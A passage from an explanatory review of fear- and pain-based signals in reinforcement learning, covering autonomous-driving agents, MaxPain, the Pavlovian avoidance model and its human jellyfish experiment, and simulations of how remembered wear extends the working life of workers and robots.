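The regular policy drives the car when calm is higher, and the emergency policy drives it when nervousness is higher. The full version learns separate values of a and b for each level. Suppose a, b and both starting levels are 0.5. A fear of 0.8 raises nervousness to 0.65 and lowers calm to 0.35, so the emergency policy takes over. If fear then drops to 0.4, nervousness is 0.525 and calm is 0.475, so the emergency policy keeps control. A fear of 0.4 wouldn't have activated it from the starting levels, so a recent fright makes the car more cautious for a while.

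The regular policy uses fear to adjust its action probabilities. It imagines the future separately for several candidate actions, then combines each action's fear with a learned estimate of its long-term cost. The new probability of an action is proportional to

old probability × exp [ (expected reward − λ × fear cost) / η ]

where η controls how sharply the policy responds. Suppose accelerating and slowing down start out equally likely. Accelerating has an expected reward of 5 and a fear cost of 2, while slowing down has a reward of 4.5 and a fear cost of 0.5. With λ and η both at 1, the scores are 3 and 4, so the probability of slowing down rises from 50% to 73%. Training then moves the policy towards these new probabilities.

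The emergency policy has a "fear boundary" that forces the car to brake at least as hard as the most dangerous nearby vehicle requires. The required deceleration is v² / 2d, where v is the closing speed and d is the distance available. For example, a car closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 25 metres away must slow by 2 metres per second every second. The calculation uses neither the world model nor the fear signal, so the "fear boundary" is ordinary physics rather than a learned fear.

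### Brain-SAD's results

Rong and colleagues tested Brain-SAD only in simulation, at junctions without traffic lights. The tests ran for three rounds of 150 episodes each, while the agents were still learning. The researchers compared Brain-SAD with 14 other methods, whose code they reproduced. An episode counted as a success if it ended without a collision.

| Method | Success, Scene B | Success, Scene C |
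|---|---|---|
| Brain-SAD | 97.56% | 97.11% |
| Iso-Dream++ | 97.29% | 94.44% |
| SafeAuto | 96.67% | 96.67% |
| FNI-RL | 96.67% | 93.48% |

Scene C had more traffic than Scene B, and two vehicles turned suddenly into the car's path instead of one. Brain-SAD's advantage over FNI-RL was larger in this more complex scene, but its advantage over the best other method was tiny in both. Brain-SAD's success rate of 97.11% over 450 episodes in Scene C means 13 collisions, compared with 15 for SafeAuto, which uses a multimodal language model.

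Brain-SAD also completed both scenes faster than any other method, but it stayed close to other vehicles. In Scene B, its median time to collision, assuming constant speeds, was about 1.0 seconds. Hybrid-Driving, another method based on a language model, had a median of 1.7 seconds, but it had 13 collisions to Brain-SAD's 11. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that their agent is "somewhat aggressive". An agent whose fear responds only to predicted collisions has no reason to keep extra distance when it expects to react in time.

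In a longer test with six junctions in a row, Brain-SAD again had the highest success rate and the shortest completion time of the four brain-inspired methods that Rong and colleagues compared.

### Does FNI-RL fear states or actions?

Rong and colleagues argue that FNI-RL's fear depends on the current state, not on the agent's next action. That would be a serious weakness, because subtracting the same fear from every action's Q-value doesn't change which action ranks highest. Suppose accelerating has a Q-value of 6 and braking has a Q-value of 5. Subtracting a state fear of 3 from both leaves 3 and 2, so the agent still accelerates. If fear is instead 3 for accelerating and 1 for braking, the results are 3 and 4, and the agent brakes.

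Intrinsic fear avoids this problem because the penalty applies to the state that follows the action, even though Lipton and colleagues' fear model takes only a state as input.

The objection is probably wrong about FNI-RL. Rong and colleagues themselves write FNI-RL's fear as a function of both state and action. They also credit FNI-RL for the kind of ensemble that Brain-SAD uses, which takes in a state and an action. If FNI-RL calculates fear from such an ensemble, braking and accelerating in the same state can produce different amounts of fear. A narrower objection, that FNI-RL's fear ignores the long-term cost that Brain-SAD adds, could still be right.

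Brain-SAD's better results don't show that it helps to make the fear signal depend on the action, because Brain-SAD also has an emergency policy and is trained differently. A direct test would be to give Brain-SAD a fear signal that is the same for every action in a state and leave everything else unchanged.

### Did the fear term itself help?

Hu and colleagues do not report an ablation in which they remove fear or curiosity from SAGE to measure what each contributes. SAGE's improvement could therefore come from the expert, the imitation, the penalty for violations or the fear signal. A useful comparison would be an agent with the same expert and the same number of takeovers, but at random times. If that agent learned equally well, fear would add little to the instruction.

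Rong and colleagues ran ablations in Scene B and the simpler Scene A. The table converts their success rates into collisions over 450 episodes.

| Version of Brain-SAD | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 6 | 11 |
| Policy choice uses uncertainty only | 17 | 12 |
| Policy choice uses collision risk only | 7 | 15 |
| Policy choice uses no imagined futures | 21 | 18 |
| Regular policy alone | 10 | 12 |
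| Regular policy alone, without fear cost | 15 | 29 |
| Emergency policy alone | 21 | 30 |
| Emergency policy alone, without required braking | 31 | 36 |
| Emergency policy alone, without required braking or fixed action limits | 60 | 81 |

Imagined futures appear to help Brain-SAD choose between its policies. Removing them raised collisions from 6 to 21 in Scene A, though the rise from 11 to 18 in Scene B could easily be chance. But without imagined futures, the system chose at random, which is a very weak baseline. A rule that switched to the emergency policy whenever the time to collision fell below two seconds would need no world model and might do as well.

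Neither part of the fear signal was consistently better than the other. Collision risk alone did better than uncertainty alone in Scene A and slightly worse in Scene B. These results are too few to help a designer choose β.

The fear cost made a larger difference in heavier traffic. Without it, the regular policy had 29 collisions in Scene B instead of 12. However, this ablation removed both the imagined fear and the learned estimate of long-term cost. Many safe-learning methods use such a cost estimate without any fear signal, and the estimate may account for most of the improvement.

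Removing the emergency policy's boundary had the largest effects, but these provide little evidence about fear. Removing the required braking added 10 collisions in Scene A and 6 in Scene B. Also removing the fixed limits on steering and acceleration added another 29 and 45. Those limits are the same on an empty road as in a near miss.

Testing two more versions of the regular policy, one with only the long-term cost estimate and one with only the fear signal, would isolate the effect of the imagined fear. If the cost estimate alone kept collisions in Scene B near 12, a designer could drop the imagined futures from the regular policy to save computation.

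## A separate fear system that fades as uncertainty falls

Intrinsic fear subtracts its penalty from the Q-learning target, so a single Q-value represents both the good and bad consequences of an action. Some designers instead give the agent a separate value for punishment and combine it with the reward value only when the agent chooses an action. The weight on the punishment value can shrink as the agent learns what to expect.

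### Why later gains can hide earlier harm

Suppose a robot has to cross three painful squares, each with a reward of −0.1, to reach a goal with a reward of 1. Without discounting, the route has a value of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A painless route to a goal with a reward of 0.7 would have the same value, so you can't tell from the Q-value alone whether a route includes painful squares.

A separate punishment value for the painful route is 0.3 in both cases because it ignores later rewards. This preserves the information about pain, but if the robot adds the two values together with fixed weights, it will still choose the painful route when the reward is large enough. Keeping the values separate lets a designer change the weight without retraining the agent, or set a limit on the punishment alone. This matters most when damage accumulates, since a robot that breaks during early learning can't collect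 later rewards.

### MaxPain

Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, started from a weakness in Q-learning. Its target is calculated as if the agent will take the best available action next, so a Q-value is a best-case prediction. Suppose two squares both lead to a goal with a reward of 1, but one of the four moves from the second square goes over a cliff, with a reward of −1. Q-learning gives both squares a value of 1, even though an agent that moves at random will fall from the second square a quarter of the time.

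Their algorithm, MaxPain, learns a worst-case prediction of punishment in parallel. A minimal version of the scheme is

Q_reward target = reward + γ max Q_reward(s′, a′)

Q_pain target = punishment + γ max Q_pain(s′, a′)

score(s, a) = (1 − w) Q_reward(s, a) − w Q_pain(s, a)

where punishment is a positive number and w is the weight on pain. Without discounting, a move to the square by the cliff has a Q_pain of 1, and a move to the other square has a Q_pain of 0. If w is 0.5, their scores are 0 and 0.5, so the agent prefers the square from which it can't fall.

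Elfwing and Seymour report that MaxPain improved performance in a grid world and in a delayed version of mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The agent learned substantially better early on and behaved much more safely while exploring. This fits their argument, because a best-case prediction is least accurate when an agent still makes many mistakes.

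A worst-case prediction can also exaggerate danger, since most places lead to harm if the agent does everything wrong from there. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cliff 20 steps away still adds 82% of its penalty to the pain value, so the value falls only slowly as the agent moves away.

*Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) examined the worst-case rule in Deep MaxPain, a neural-network version of the algorithm. Deep MaxPain's punishment module learns which actions lead to the most harm, and the agent then reverses those preferences. This worked better than training the module on best-case predictions. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is among the latest papers on the approach.

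### The Pavlovian avoidance model

MaxPain leaves open how much weight pain should have and whether that weight should change. Seymour and other researchers took up this question in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong et al., 2025), which describes a model with an instrumental learner and a Pavlovian one.

The instrumental learner is ordinary Q-learning with a learning rate α, trained on rewards and punishments together. Its prediction error is

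δ = R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The Pavlovian learner sees only the punishments and learns how much pain to expect from each state:

p = −min(R, 0)

V_p(s) ← V_p(s) + α [ p + γ V_p(s′) − V_p(s) ]

A reward of −0.1 counts as a punishment of 0.1, and a reward of 1 counts as a punishment of 0. V_p is an average over what the agent actually does, rather than a worst-case prediction like MaxPain's, so it falls as the agent becomes more careful.

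In each state, one or more actions count as withdrawal. The model scores the actions as follows:

score(s, a) = (1 − ω) Q(s, a) + ω V_p(s), if a is a withdrawal action

score(s, a) = (1 − ω) Q(s, a), otherwise

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. The model adds V_p only to withdrawal, so V_p can change which action ranks highest even though it has a single value for each state. The agent then picks an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely.

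Suppose going forward has a Q-value of 0.5, withdrawing has a Q-value of 0.4, and V_p is 0.3. With ω at 0.1, the scores are 0.45 for going forward and 0.36 + 0.03 = 0.39 for withdrawing. With ω at 0.5, they are 0.25 and 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. Withdrawing scores higher when ω is above 0.25.

The agent also needs a way to identify which actions are withdrawals. In the grid worlds, the researchers identified them by pre-training the agent in the same environment, from random starting points and with only the punishments switched on. The agent therefore starts its task with a learned direction of retreat from each square, but not a learned level of fear.

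### How surprise sets the weight

Mahajan and colleagues tested fixed values of ω and a flexible version that depends on how uncertain the agent is. They measure uncertainty by the average size of recent prediction errors, which psychologists call Pearce-Hall associability:

Ω ← (1 − α_Ω α) Ω + α_Ω α |δ|

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

In the main grid world, α is 0.1 and α_Ω is 0.6, so each new error has a weight of 0.06 in the average. The multiplier κ is 6.5. The Q-values and Ω start at 0.

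The table shows three surprises for an agent at the start of learning. Each square is new to the agent, so the error equals the reward.

| Event | Error δ | New average Ω | New weight ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters a painful square | −0.1 | 0.94 × 0 + 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.0060 | 0.04 |
| Enters another painful square | −0.1 | 0.94 × 0.0060 + 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.0116 | 0.08 |
| Reaches the goal | 1 | 0.94 × 0.0116 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.0709 | 0.46 |

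The goal raises the weight on fear far more than the pain does because the formula uses the absolute value of the error. This is defensible if the error represents uncertainty in general. A designer who wanted only bad surprises to cause caution could average only the negative errors.

Fear also has no influence before the first surprise, because Mahajan and colleagues started Ω at 0. They saw no principled way to choose another value. Starting Ω at about 0.15 would put ω close to 1, which would suit a robot that needs to be careful from its first step.

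Without further surprises, ω shrinks by 6% per update and halves after about 11 updates. The paper is ambiguous about what counts as an update. The text describes a running average at each state, but the equation has a single Ω. With a single average, 11 uneventful steps anywhere would halve the agent's response to a cliff, whereas with one average per state, the agent would have to visit the edge of the cliff 11 times without a surprise. Keeping one average per state is safer, because uneventful steps elsewhere are no evidence about the cliff.

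### Results in the grid worlds

In the main test, the agent started in one corner of a grid and had to reach a goal in the opposite corner, which gave a reward of 1. Each painful square gave a penalty of 0.1. One move in ten went sideways instead of the chosen way. The researchers ran each agent ten times for 1,000 episodes, measuring safety by its total pain and efficiency by its total steps.

Among the fixed weights, an ω of 0.5 gave the least pain, but the agent needed more steps than at 0.1. At 0.9, the agent lost track of the goal and did badly on both measures, since an episode continues until the agent reaches the goal. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the one with a fixed weight of 0.5 and much more efficient. Its weight fell as it learned and settled at 0.42. The weight stayed above zero because the sideways moves kept producing errors.

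The flexible agent's weight settled at 0.42, not far below 0.5, which makes the benefit of flexibility hard to judge. Mahajan and colleagues didn't report results for an agent with a weight fixed at 0.42 in this test. Such an agent might have done about as well, in which case the right average amount of fear would matter more than its timing. The flexible agent was also better tuned. The researchers searched for the α_Ω and κ that best balanced pain and steps in each environment, while the fixed agents had three widely spaced settings. They acknowledge this and claim only that some settings improve the trade-off, though they also found that nearby settings worked.

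The weight also makes the agent's choices more random, because multiplying Q-values by 1 − ω shrinks the differences between them. Without fear, an action with a Q-value 0.1 higher than another's is about 13 times as likely to be chosen by the end of training. With ω at 0.9, it is only 1.3 times as likely, if neither action is a withdrawal. Some of the poor performance at 0.9 may therefore come from random movement rather than excessive fear. Leaving the Q-values unscaled and adding only ω V_p would separate the two effects.

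The case for flexibility is stronger where conditions change. In one test, the researchers moved the goal to another corner after 500 episodes. The agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 was slow to adapt, while the flexible one found the new goal efficiently. In another, the agent could stay still but would remain in pain if it did. With constant fear it often stayed there, while with flexible fear it left and reached the goal. The best fixed weight also differed between a maze with painful walls, taken from Elfwing and Seymour's work, and a grid with a moving predator, so a designer would have to tune a fixed weight for each environment. The flexible rule also needed tuning in each.

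### The T-maze and the three routes

Two further simulations used only fixed weights. In the T-maze, the left arm led to a reward of 0.1 and the right arm to a reward of 1, but painful squares on the right subtracted at least 0.5 in total. An agent with no separate fear reached the two goals about equally often. As ω increased, agents chose the left arm more often. Because they rarely entered the right arm, the value of its reward spread less far back along the path.

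Mahajan and colleagues present this as an advantage because giving up a large reward to avoid an immediate loss loosely limits the damage the agent can suffer. They describe the right-hand goal as only marginally better after discounting, but before discounting the right arm can earn up to 0.5, five times as much as the left. Strong fear can therefore make the agent worse off by its own reward, as it could for the agent that refused the elixir in Malfaz and Salichs' game. Avoiding the right arm makes sense if the pain stands for damage that is worse than the reward function assumes.

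In the three-route task, the agent could choose between routes with different amounts of pain. Raising the fixed weight to 0.7 made the agent safer, but above 0.7 it accumulated more pain and took more steps. With a weight of 0.9, it spent more time on the longest route, which had no painful squares, but wandered for so long that sideways moves took it onto painful squares anyway.

### The jellyfish experiment

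Mahajan and colleagues then looked for signs of fading fear in people. They analysed data from 28 healthy participants, who wore a virtual-reality headset and saw a jellyfish of one of four colours on each trial. Participants could touch the jellyfish or pull their hand back, and either response could lead to a painful electric shock. The shock was set at 80% of the strongest level the person was willing to accept for the whole session.

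Each colour appeared on 60 of the 240 trials. The table gives the chance of a shock.

| Jellyfish | First 120 trials | Last 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% if touched, 80% if not | Same |
| 2 | 80% if touched, 20% if not | Same |
| 3 | 50% either way | 20% if touched, 80% if not |
| 4 | 50% either way | 80% if touched, 20% if not |

If fear depends on uncertainty, people should pull back too often in the first half, when two of the jellyfish are uncontrollable, and less often in the second half.

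Participants received 88.96 shocks on average. Random responses would have led to about 120 and perfect ones to about 66, so people learned a little over half of what they could have. No direct test of the main prediction reached significance. The bias towards withdrawal in the first half narrowly missed it (p = 0.0504), and there was no sign that the bias shrank as the jellyfish became controllable (p = 0.76). The researchers note that their measure couldn't distinguish fearful withdrawals from random ones.

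They therefore compared four models of the participants' behaviour. The baseline bias in the table is a constant tendency to touch or withdraw, and most participants were biased towards touching. The scores estimate how well each model predicts data left out of the fitting, and lower is better.

| Model | Choices only | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental learning | 8,201.5 | 12,539.1 |
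| With a baseline bias | 7,960.0 | 12,303.0 |
| With a baseline bias and fixed fear | 7,947.8 | 12,296.4 |
| With a baseline bias and flexible fear | 7,863.8 | 12,205.5 |

The baseline bias brought the largest improvement, about 242 points for choices. Fixed fear added only 12 points, and making it flexible added another 84. In the fitted model, ω declined over the session.

This supports a change over time, but not necessarily in fear. When ω falls, the factor 1 − ω rises, so the model also predicts that people will follow what they have learned more consistently. People often become more consistent with practice anyway. The researchers fitted one fixed level of randomness per person, so the model could represent such an improvement only through ω. Comparing the flexible model with one that had fixed fear and falling randomness would show which explanation is better.

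Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of the design. Uncertainty only ever decreased, so they couldn't separate its effect from the passage of time. A stricter experiment would include jellyfish that start controllable and later become unpredictable. If fear follows uncertainty, it should then rise late in the session, which practice alone wouldn't explain.

People withdrew slightly faster than they touched, as a fear reflex would predict. To model this, the researchers assumed that evidence for one response accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and accumulates faster when the two responses' scores are further apart. The flexible model again fitted best. However, Mahajan (2025) says in his doctoral thesis, *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, that the model reproduced the general shape of the reaction times but not the difference between touching and withdrawing.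 He attributes this failure to the simplifying assumption that accumulation always starts midway between the two responses.

### The reviewers' objections

*eLife* published *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision making* with the reviewers' comments. The journal judged the work important and the evidence convincing overall, but one reviewer doubted that the model needs a separate fear system, because an ordinary Q-learner might behave just as safely if the designer made every punishment larger.

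This is probably right in the T-maze. If the penalty for each painful square were doubled, the right arm would be worth at most 1 − 1 = 0, and an ordinary Q-learner would choose the left. Mahajan and colleagues accept that a larger penalty might work and don't claim that a separate system is necessary. They answer that the brain regions involved in Pavlovian fear are well known, whereas nobody has reliably located a setting for sensitivity to punishment. That is a reason to use the model for people, but not for robots. Their other answer, that rewards can't erase a separate memory of punishment, applies to both. Like Lipton and colleagues, though, they didn't test a larger penalty, which would be simpler.

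The same reviewer objected that the simulations and the human experiment have little in common. The simulated agent makes many moves to reach a reward, while the participants made one-step choices and could only avoid pain. Mahajan and colleagues reply that both models come from the same equations, with a different set of actions and a simpler learning rule for single choices. The mathematics is consistent, but the experiment can't show how people trade reward against safety, because the participants had no reward to pursue. A separate virtual maze experiment with 16 participants resembled the simulation more closely, but the researchers say more work is needed to identify which systems guided people's behaviour there.

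The reviewer also found the jellyfish task artificial, since few people would keep touching something that had stung them dozens of times, and real jellyfish don't sting people for moving away. More seriously for engineers, the reviewer pointed out that the model isn't strictly safe. It limits accumulated pain, but a large enough reward can still lead the agent to sudden destruction. The reviewer suggested ruling out any plan whose losses pass a fixed threshold. The researchers replied that their focus was safe exploration, and left more sophisticated safe behaviour, such as escape, to future work.

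Another reviewer noted that an agent would have to encounter a lot of danger in pre-training to learn its withdrawal actions. The researchers replied that animals could have evolved these responses. A robot has no evolutionary history, so its designer would have to write the withdrawal rules by hand or train them in a simulator. The grid-world pain totals cover only the 1,000 episodes after pre-training, which makes the model look safer than it would be for a robot that had to learn everything in the real world.

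This reviewer also asked whether the agent could instead maximize its conditional value at risk, the average of only its worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. The researchers agree that this could produce similar caution, but they argue that it solves the wrong problem because it ignores all the better outcomes. They add that it might not explain why people withdraw faster than they approach.

### When fading fear is unsafe

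The model works best when harm is frequent and survivable, like the pain in the grid worlds. It handles rare dangers less well. Suppose a bridge collapses on one crossing in 1,000, causing a harm of 1, and it collapses on the agent's first crossing. With the grid-world settings and a separate Ω for the bridge, V_p rises to 0.1 and ω to 0.39. After 50 safe crossings, V_p has fallen to about 0.0005 and ω to 0.06. The push to withdraw, ω V_p, is then more than a thousand times weaker than it was just after the collapse.

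Fifty safe crossings don't justify that much confidence. At the 95% confidence level, they are still consistent with a collapse risk of up to 5.8% per crossing. The agent's fear fades because its recent predictions were accurate, but a prediction of "no collapse" is accurate almost every time, even on a dangerous bridge.

Mahajan and colleagues call the fear memory "un-erasable", but it is protected only from rewards. Each safe visit lowers V_p by 10%, leaving aside any pain expected later. Maggie's worst remembered outcome had the opposite problem of never fading. A designer could choose something in between by making V_p update more slowly after safety than after harm. If each safe crossing lowered V_p by 0.1%, it would keep 95% of its value after 50 crossings and 37% after 1,000.

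People seem to lose fear slowly. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli*, participants gave up rewards to avoid a cue they had learned to fear. Their avoidance decreased over 324 trials without the unpleasant outcome but was still strong at the end. With the grid-world settings, ω would have halved about 29 times by then.

Changing dangers are also a problem because ω, like SAGE's curiosity, rises only after a prediction fails. If someone removes the bridge's railing, the agent crosses with the same low fear as before until it falls or something else surprises it.

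An agent that stores its Q-values in a neural network could also lose both the fear system's protection and its own learned avoidance during the same long safe stretch. After it learns to avoid a disaster, its experience becomes predictable and ω falls. Meanwhile, the network may lose the low Q-values that kept the agent away, as with Lipton and colleagues' DQN. Mahajan and colleagues used tables in the grid worlds, so those experiments don't test for this.

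Setting a minimum value for ω would by itself help little in the bridge example, because after 50 safe crossings even an ω of 0.5 adds only 0.00026 to the score for withdrawing. The designer would also have to preserve the memory of the harm, for instance with the slower decay or a permanent list of dangerous states like the one in intrinsic fear.

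## Remembering harm over a single lifetime

A real robot keeps the wear from every job it has done, whereas a simulated agent that crashes usually starts its next episode with an undamaged body. The robot therefore needs a signal that tracks the state of its body, and it may need to remember that signal for years. It can't collect a list of its own fatal accidents, as an agent with intrinsic fear does. It also can't rely on a fear that fades after a run of uneventful steps, as in the Pavlovian avoidance model, because wear can build up without any surprise.

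### Staying close to a healthy state

Homeostatic reinforcement learning bases reward on bodily drives like those of Malfaz and Salichs' agent. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an agent's overall drive as the distance between its body's state and the desired levels, or setpoints:

D(H) = [ Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ ]^(1/m)

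where hᵢ is the current level of a variable such as temperature or glucose, h*ᵢ is its setpoint, and n and m control how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that it causes:

r = D(H) − D(H′)

With a single variable, n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the deviation. A unit of food is then worth 9 − 4 = 5 to an agent three units short of energy and 1 − 0 = 1 to an agent one unit short.

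This reward protects the body only if the agent discounts the future. Without discounting, every route between the same two states earns the same total reward, as in potential-based shaping, so an agent could come close to death and recover with no net loss of reward. With discounting, the agent loses more reward the longer a deviation lasts. Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximizing discounted reward is then the same as minimizing discounted deviation.

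They also show how an agent can avoid lethal states it has never experienced. A simulated agent began 30 units from its setpoint and could move one unit either way at each step. Every step outwards brought an immediate punishment, so the agent drifted back to the setpoint, and in a million steps it never went beyond 40. But this agent could undo every step. An agent cannot reverse worn cartilage or a cracked bearing, and the damage may be serious before it has learned which activity causes it. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends the approach with deep learning, but it again models eating, where an agent can make up a deficit.

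### A pain reflex that lasts for seconds

In *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, Kuehn and Haddadin (2016) built a signal that rises with the pressure on the robot's artificial skin, the depth and speed at which an object pushes in, and the number of repeated contacts. They distinguish this signal from the emotional experience of pain, which they do not model.

The robot sorts each contact into one of four classes. It ignores a painless touch, retracts smoothly in response to light pain, and retracts faster and further in response to moderate pain. If the pain is severe, it abandons its task, supports only its own weight, and waits for a person to help.

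They tested the reflexes on a robot arm with a touch sensor at its tip. A person pressed the sensor with a finger and, in another test, held a cup of boiling water against it. The arm moved each joint by 5 degrees to get away from the cup and waited four seconds before it began to recover.

After light or moderate pain, the signal decays and the arm returns to its original position. This works well for a passing collision. But if the hot cup were still there, the arm would touch it again, because the arm keeps no lasting record of what caused the pain signal.

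### Wear that the agent can't measure safely

In *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, Maass (2026) asks what an agent with only one body should remember. Nociception is the detection of potentially damaging stimuli. The preprint reports only simulations, and Maass states that the model implements nothing affective.

In simplified form, the agent's body wears according to

M′ = M − d / κ

where M is the body's remaining integrity, d is the wear from the current work, and κ is the body's wear resistance. The agent doesn't know κ, which differs from one body to the next.

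The agent can't discover κ safely either. Suppose two bodies have wear resistances of 1 and 2. After a total wear of 0.02, their integrity differs by only 0.01, too little to detect in a noisy signal. After a total wear of 0.4, the difference is 0.2, but the weaker body has lost 40% of its integrity. Maass tried to predict κ from everything the simulated agent observed between the ages of 20 and 40, and could explain at most 4% of the variation in κ.

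The agent receives a felt signal that depends on the load of its current activity and the condition of its tissue, so the same activity hurts more as the body wears down. Because the signal occurs only during the harmful activity, it shows which activity is causing the harm, but it stops when the agent switches to something else.

For each activity, the agent remembers the most recent output and the most recent felt cost. It then divides its time to

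maximize Σ share × remembered output

subject to Σ share × remembered cost ≤ τ

where τ is a ceiling on felt cost. The ceiling prevents high output from justifying unlimited pain. In the main simulation, τ is 0.38. Maass took the cost that a fresh knee feels during a typical mix of work and multiplied it by 4.4/3.0, the ratio of the pressure at which cartilage damage begins to the peak pressure in an intact knee. The 4.4 itself comes from another model, and Maass calls it a "soft anchor".

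### Why forgetting sends the agent back

Maass's agent has no felt cost for work it hasn't tried, so it treats that cost as zero. When the ceiling rules out its current job, it therefore moves to the best-paid job it hasn't tried, even if a gentler one is available.

Suppose a floor layer can do three kinds of work, with the outputs and knee loads that Maass assigns them. Laying floors produces 100 per year at a felt knee load of 0.90, laying carpet produces 90 at 0.75, and laying screed (the smooth layer under a floor) produces 75 at 0.55. For simplicity, the worker does one kind of work per year, the loads stay constant, and the ceiling is 0.60. The knee wears out after a total load of 9.

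| | Remembers nothing | Remembers only last year | Remembers every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Floors | Floors | Floors |
| Year 2 | Floors | Carpet | Carpet |
| Year 3 | Floors | Floors | Screed |
| Year 4 | Floors | Carpet | Screed |
| Years until the knee wears out | 10.0 | 10.8 | 15.4 |
| Total output | 1,000 | 1,033 | 1,192 |

The worker who remembers nothing starts every year believing that all three jobs are painless. The ceiling therefore rules out none of them, and the worker chooses the best-paid job again. The worker feels the pain only after making that choice and has forgotten it by the next one. This argument holds for any number of jobs and any level of pain.

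A worker who remembers only the past year avoids floors for one year. By the end of that year, the memory of carpet has replaced the memory of floors, so floors seem harmless again. The worker alternates between these two jobs, which are the most harmful, and never tries screed, which is less harmful. Only a worker with a lasting memory rules out both and reaches screed.

The argument assumes that the agent treats untried work as having no cost and learns the cost of each kind of work only by doing it. If the worker had known all three costs from the start, they would have chosen screed in the first year, even without memory.

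### The simulated floor layers

Maass's full simulation has eight kinds of work and 2,000 bodies. Each body starts work at 16 and can continue to 65, but its career ends earlier if its output over three years falls below half the healthy level. Each body goes through the same career under several rules, and the table gives the averages.

| Agent | Age when work ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
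| Feels nothing and works at full effort | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels the signal but keeps only the latest reading | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels the signal and remembers | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Avoids heavy work from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

With the signal and memory, 69.3% of the bodies worked longer than they did without them, and the other 30.7% reached 65 either way. The abstract's claim that "none lose" is true only of career length, because 23.1% of the bodies produced less over their careers.

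Without lasting memory, the signal added only about one year instead of 4.4. Maass found that this figure varied from 0.5 to 1.0 years depending on how the program broke ties between equally good plans. In a separate run of 1,000 bodies that kept no readings, the signal added nothing, as expected from the argument.

The agents' work histories support the explanation. The forgetful agent returned to heavy work an average of 6.6 times per career, while the remembering agent never did. In the last five years of work, the forgetful agent spent 70% of its time on its knees, compared with 44% for the remembering agent.

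The benefit depends on how badly wear affects the knee. In the main simulation, a badly worn knee loses 18 degrees of bend. When Maass reduced this to 8 degrees, the signal and memory added only about 1.5 years and lowered career output. Maass chose 18 degrees by comparing the results with disability pensions among 325,549 Swedish construction workers. About 18.5% of those workers received a pension. The remembering agent lost its work in 43.5% of lives at 18 degrees and 9.9% at 8 degrees. The 8-degree setting is closer to the Swedish rate, but it produced no exits before age 40, whereas the Swedish data include some.

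### Knowing the heavy work in advance

The agent that avoided heavy work from the first day had a longer career than the agent that felt and remembered harm. Another agent without the signal assumed that each kind of work always did twice the harm it does to a fresh knee, and it lasted until 61.6. When it assumed 1.25 times the harm instead, its output reached 37.0, also higher than the remembering agent's.

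Maass excludes these agents as a baseline because someone new to a trade doesn't know which work is gentlest. That is reasonable for measuring what one body can learn by itself. But the comparison matters to a robot designer, because a manufacturer often knows which tasks put the most load on each joint and can program the robot to limit them.

A designer can also train a policy on many simulated bodies before deployment. Maass did this with and without the felt signal, and the signal added only 0.65 years while lowering output by 0.54. The agent without the signal had already learned to spare its knees during training, so the signal had less to add.

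The result reversed when a rule capped kneeling for every worker. Agents with the signal and memory then worked about a year less on average than agents without them, and 43.6% of the bodies lost working time. Where a safety rule already limits exposure, more caution can lead to an agent losing its job.

### The care robot, the fleet and the rover

Maass argues that a harm signal is worth having only when the individual can't predict the threat, can avoid it easily and would lose a lot by ignoring it. The paper applies the idea to three kinds of machine. The table gives their average service life in months, partly calculated from the paper's percentages.

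| Machine | No signal | Cautious from the start | Signal, no lasting memory | Signal and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot | 51.5 | 167.5 | 323.3 | 289.2 |
| Fleet machine | 74.9 | 86 | 76 | At least 100 |
| Rover | 120.1 | 301 | 316 | 318 |

The care robot lifts patients until it loses its certification. The signal made it last more than six times as long, but adding memory shortened its working life by 34.2 months and reduced its output. Unlike the floor layer, this robot can estimate the strain of work it has never done from the load each activity puts on each motor, so it can find the gentlest activity without trying the others first. Memory only made it more cautious, which is another case of over-avoidance.

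Each machine in the fleet has a hidden defect that makes one of eight kinds of work dangerous. A first incident raises the risk of another 14-fold, a figure based on disk-drive failures. A third incident ends the machine's service. Memory was essential here because a machine that remembered its first incident could avoid that kind of work for good. Every machine that did so was still running when the simulation ended at 100 months.

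Agents trained on the fleet task gave a similar result. The complete agent lost 15% of its machines, compared with 55% without the signal and 53% without the memory. Maass predicted this pattern before building the simulation, which makes it stronger evidence than an explanation found afterwards. However, Maass also chose a task that met the theory's conditions.

In this version, every machine had a defect. When Maass gave a defect to only 9% of them, agents trained with the usual amount of random exploration lost 75% of the defective machines with the signal and 76% without it. Training apparently included too few defective machines for the agent to learn how to protect them. Turning off the extra exploration reduced losses with the signal to 61%.

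The rover's wear depends predictably on its load, so simple caution provided most of the benefit. The signal added about another 15 months, and memory added almost nothing.

An agent may also retain information without a separate memory. When Maass trained the fleet with a different search method, agents without the memory module avoided every loss. They could see their previous action, so avoiding a kind of work at one step led them to avoid it at the next. A designer testing whether memory matters therefore has to check what else carries information forward.

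One test went against the theory. When Maass removed all the memory-like inputs from trained knee agents, their careers became slightly longer, at 46.9 years compared with 46.3. Maass suspects that having fewer inputs made learning easier. That could be right, but no one has separated this effect from the effect of losing memory. For now, the evidence that trained agents need memory comes mainly from the fleet.

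### Testing an injury that may have healed

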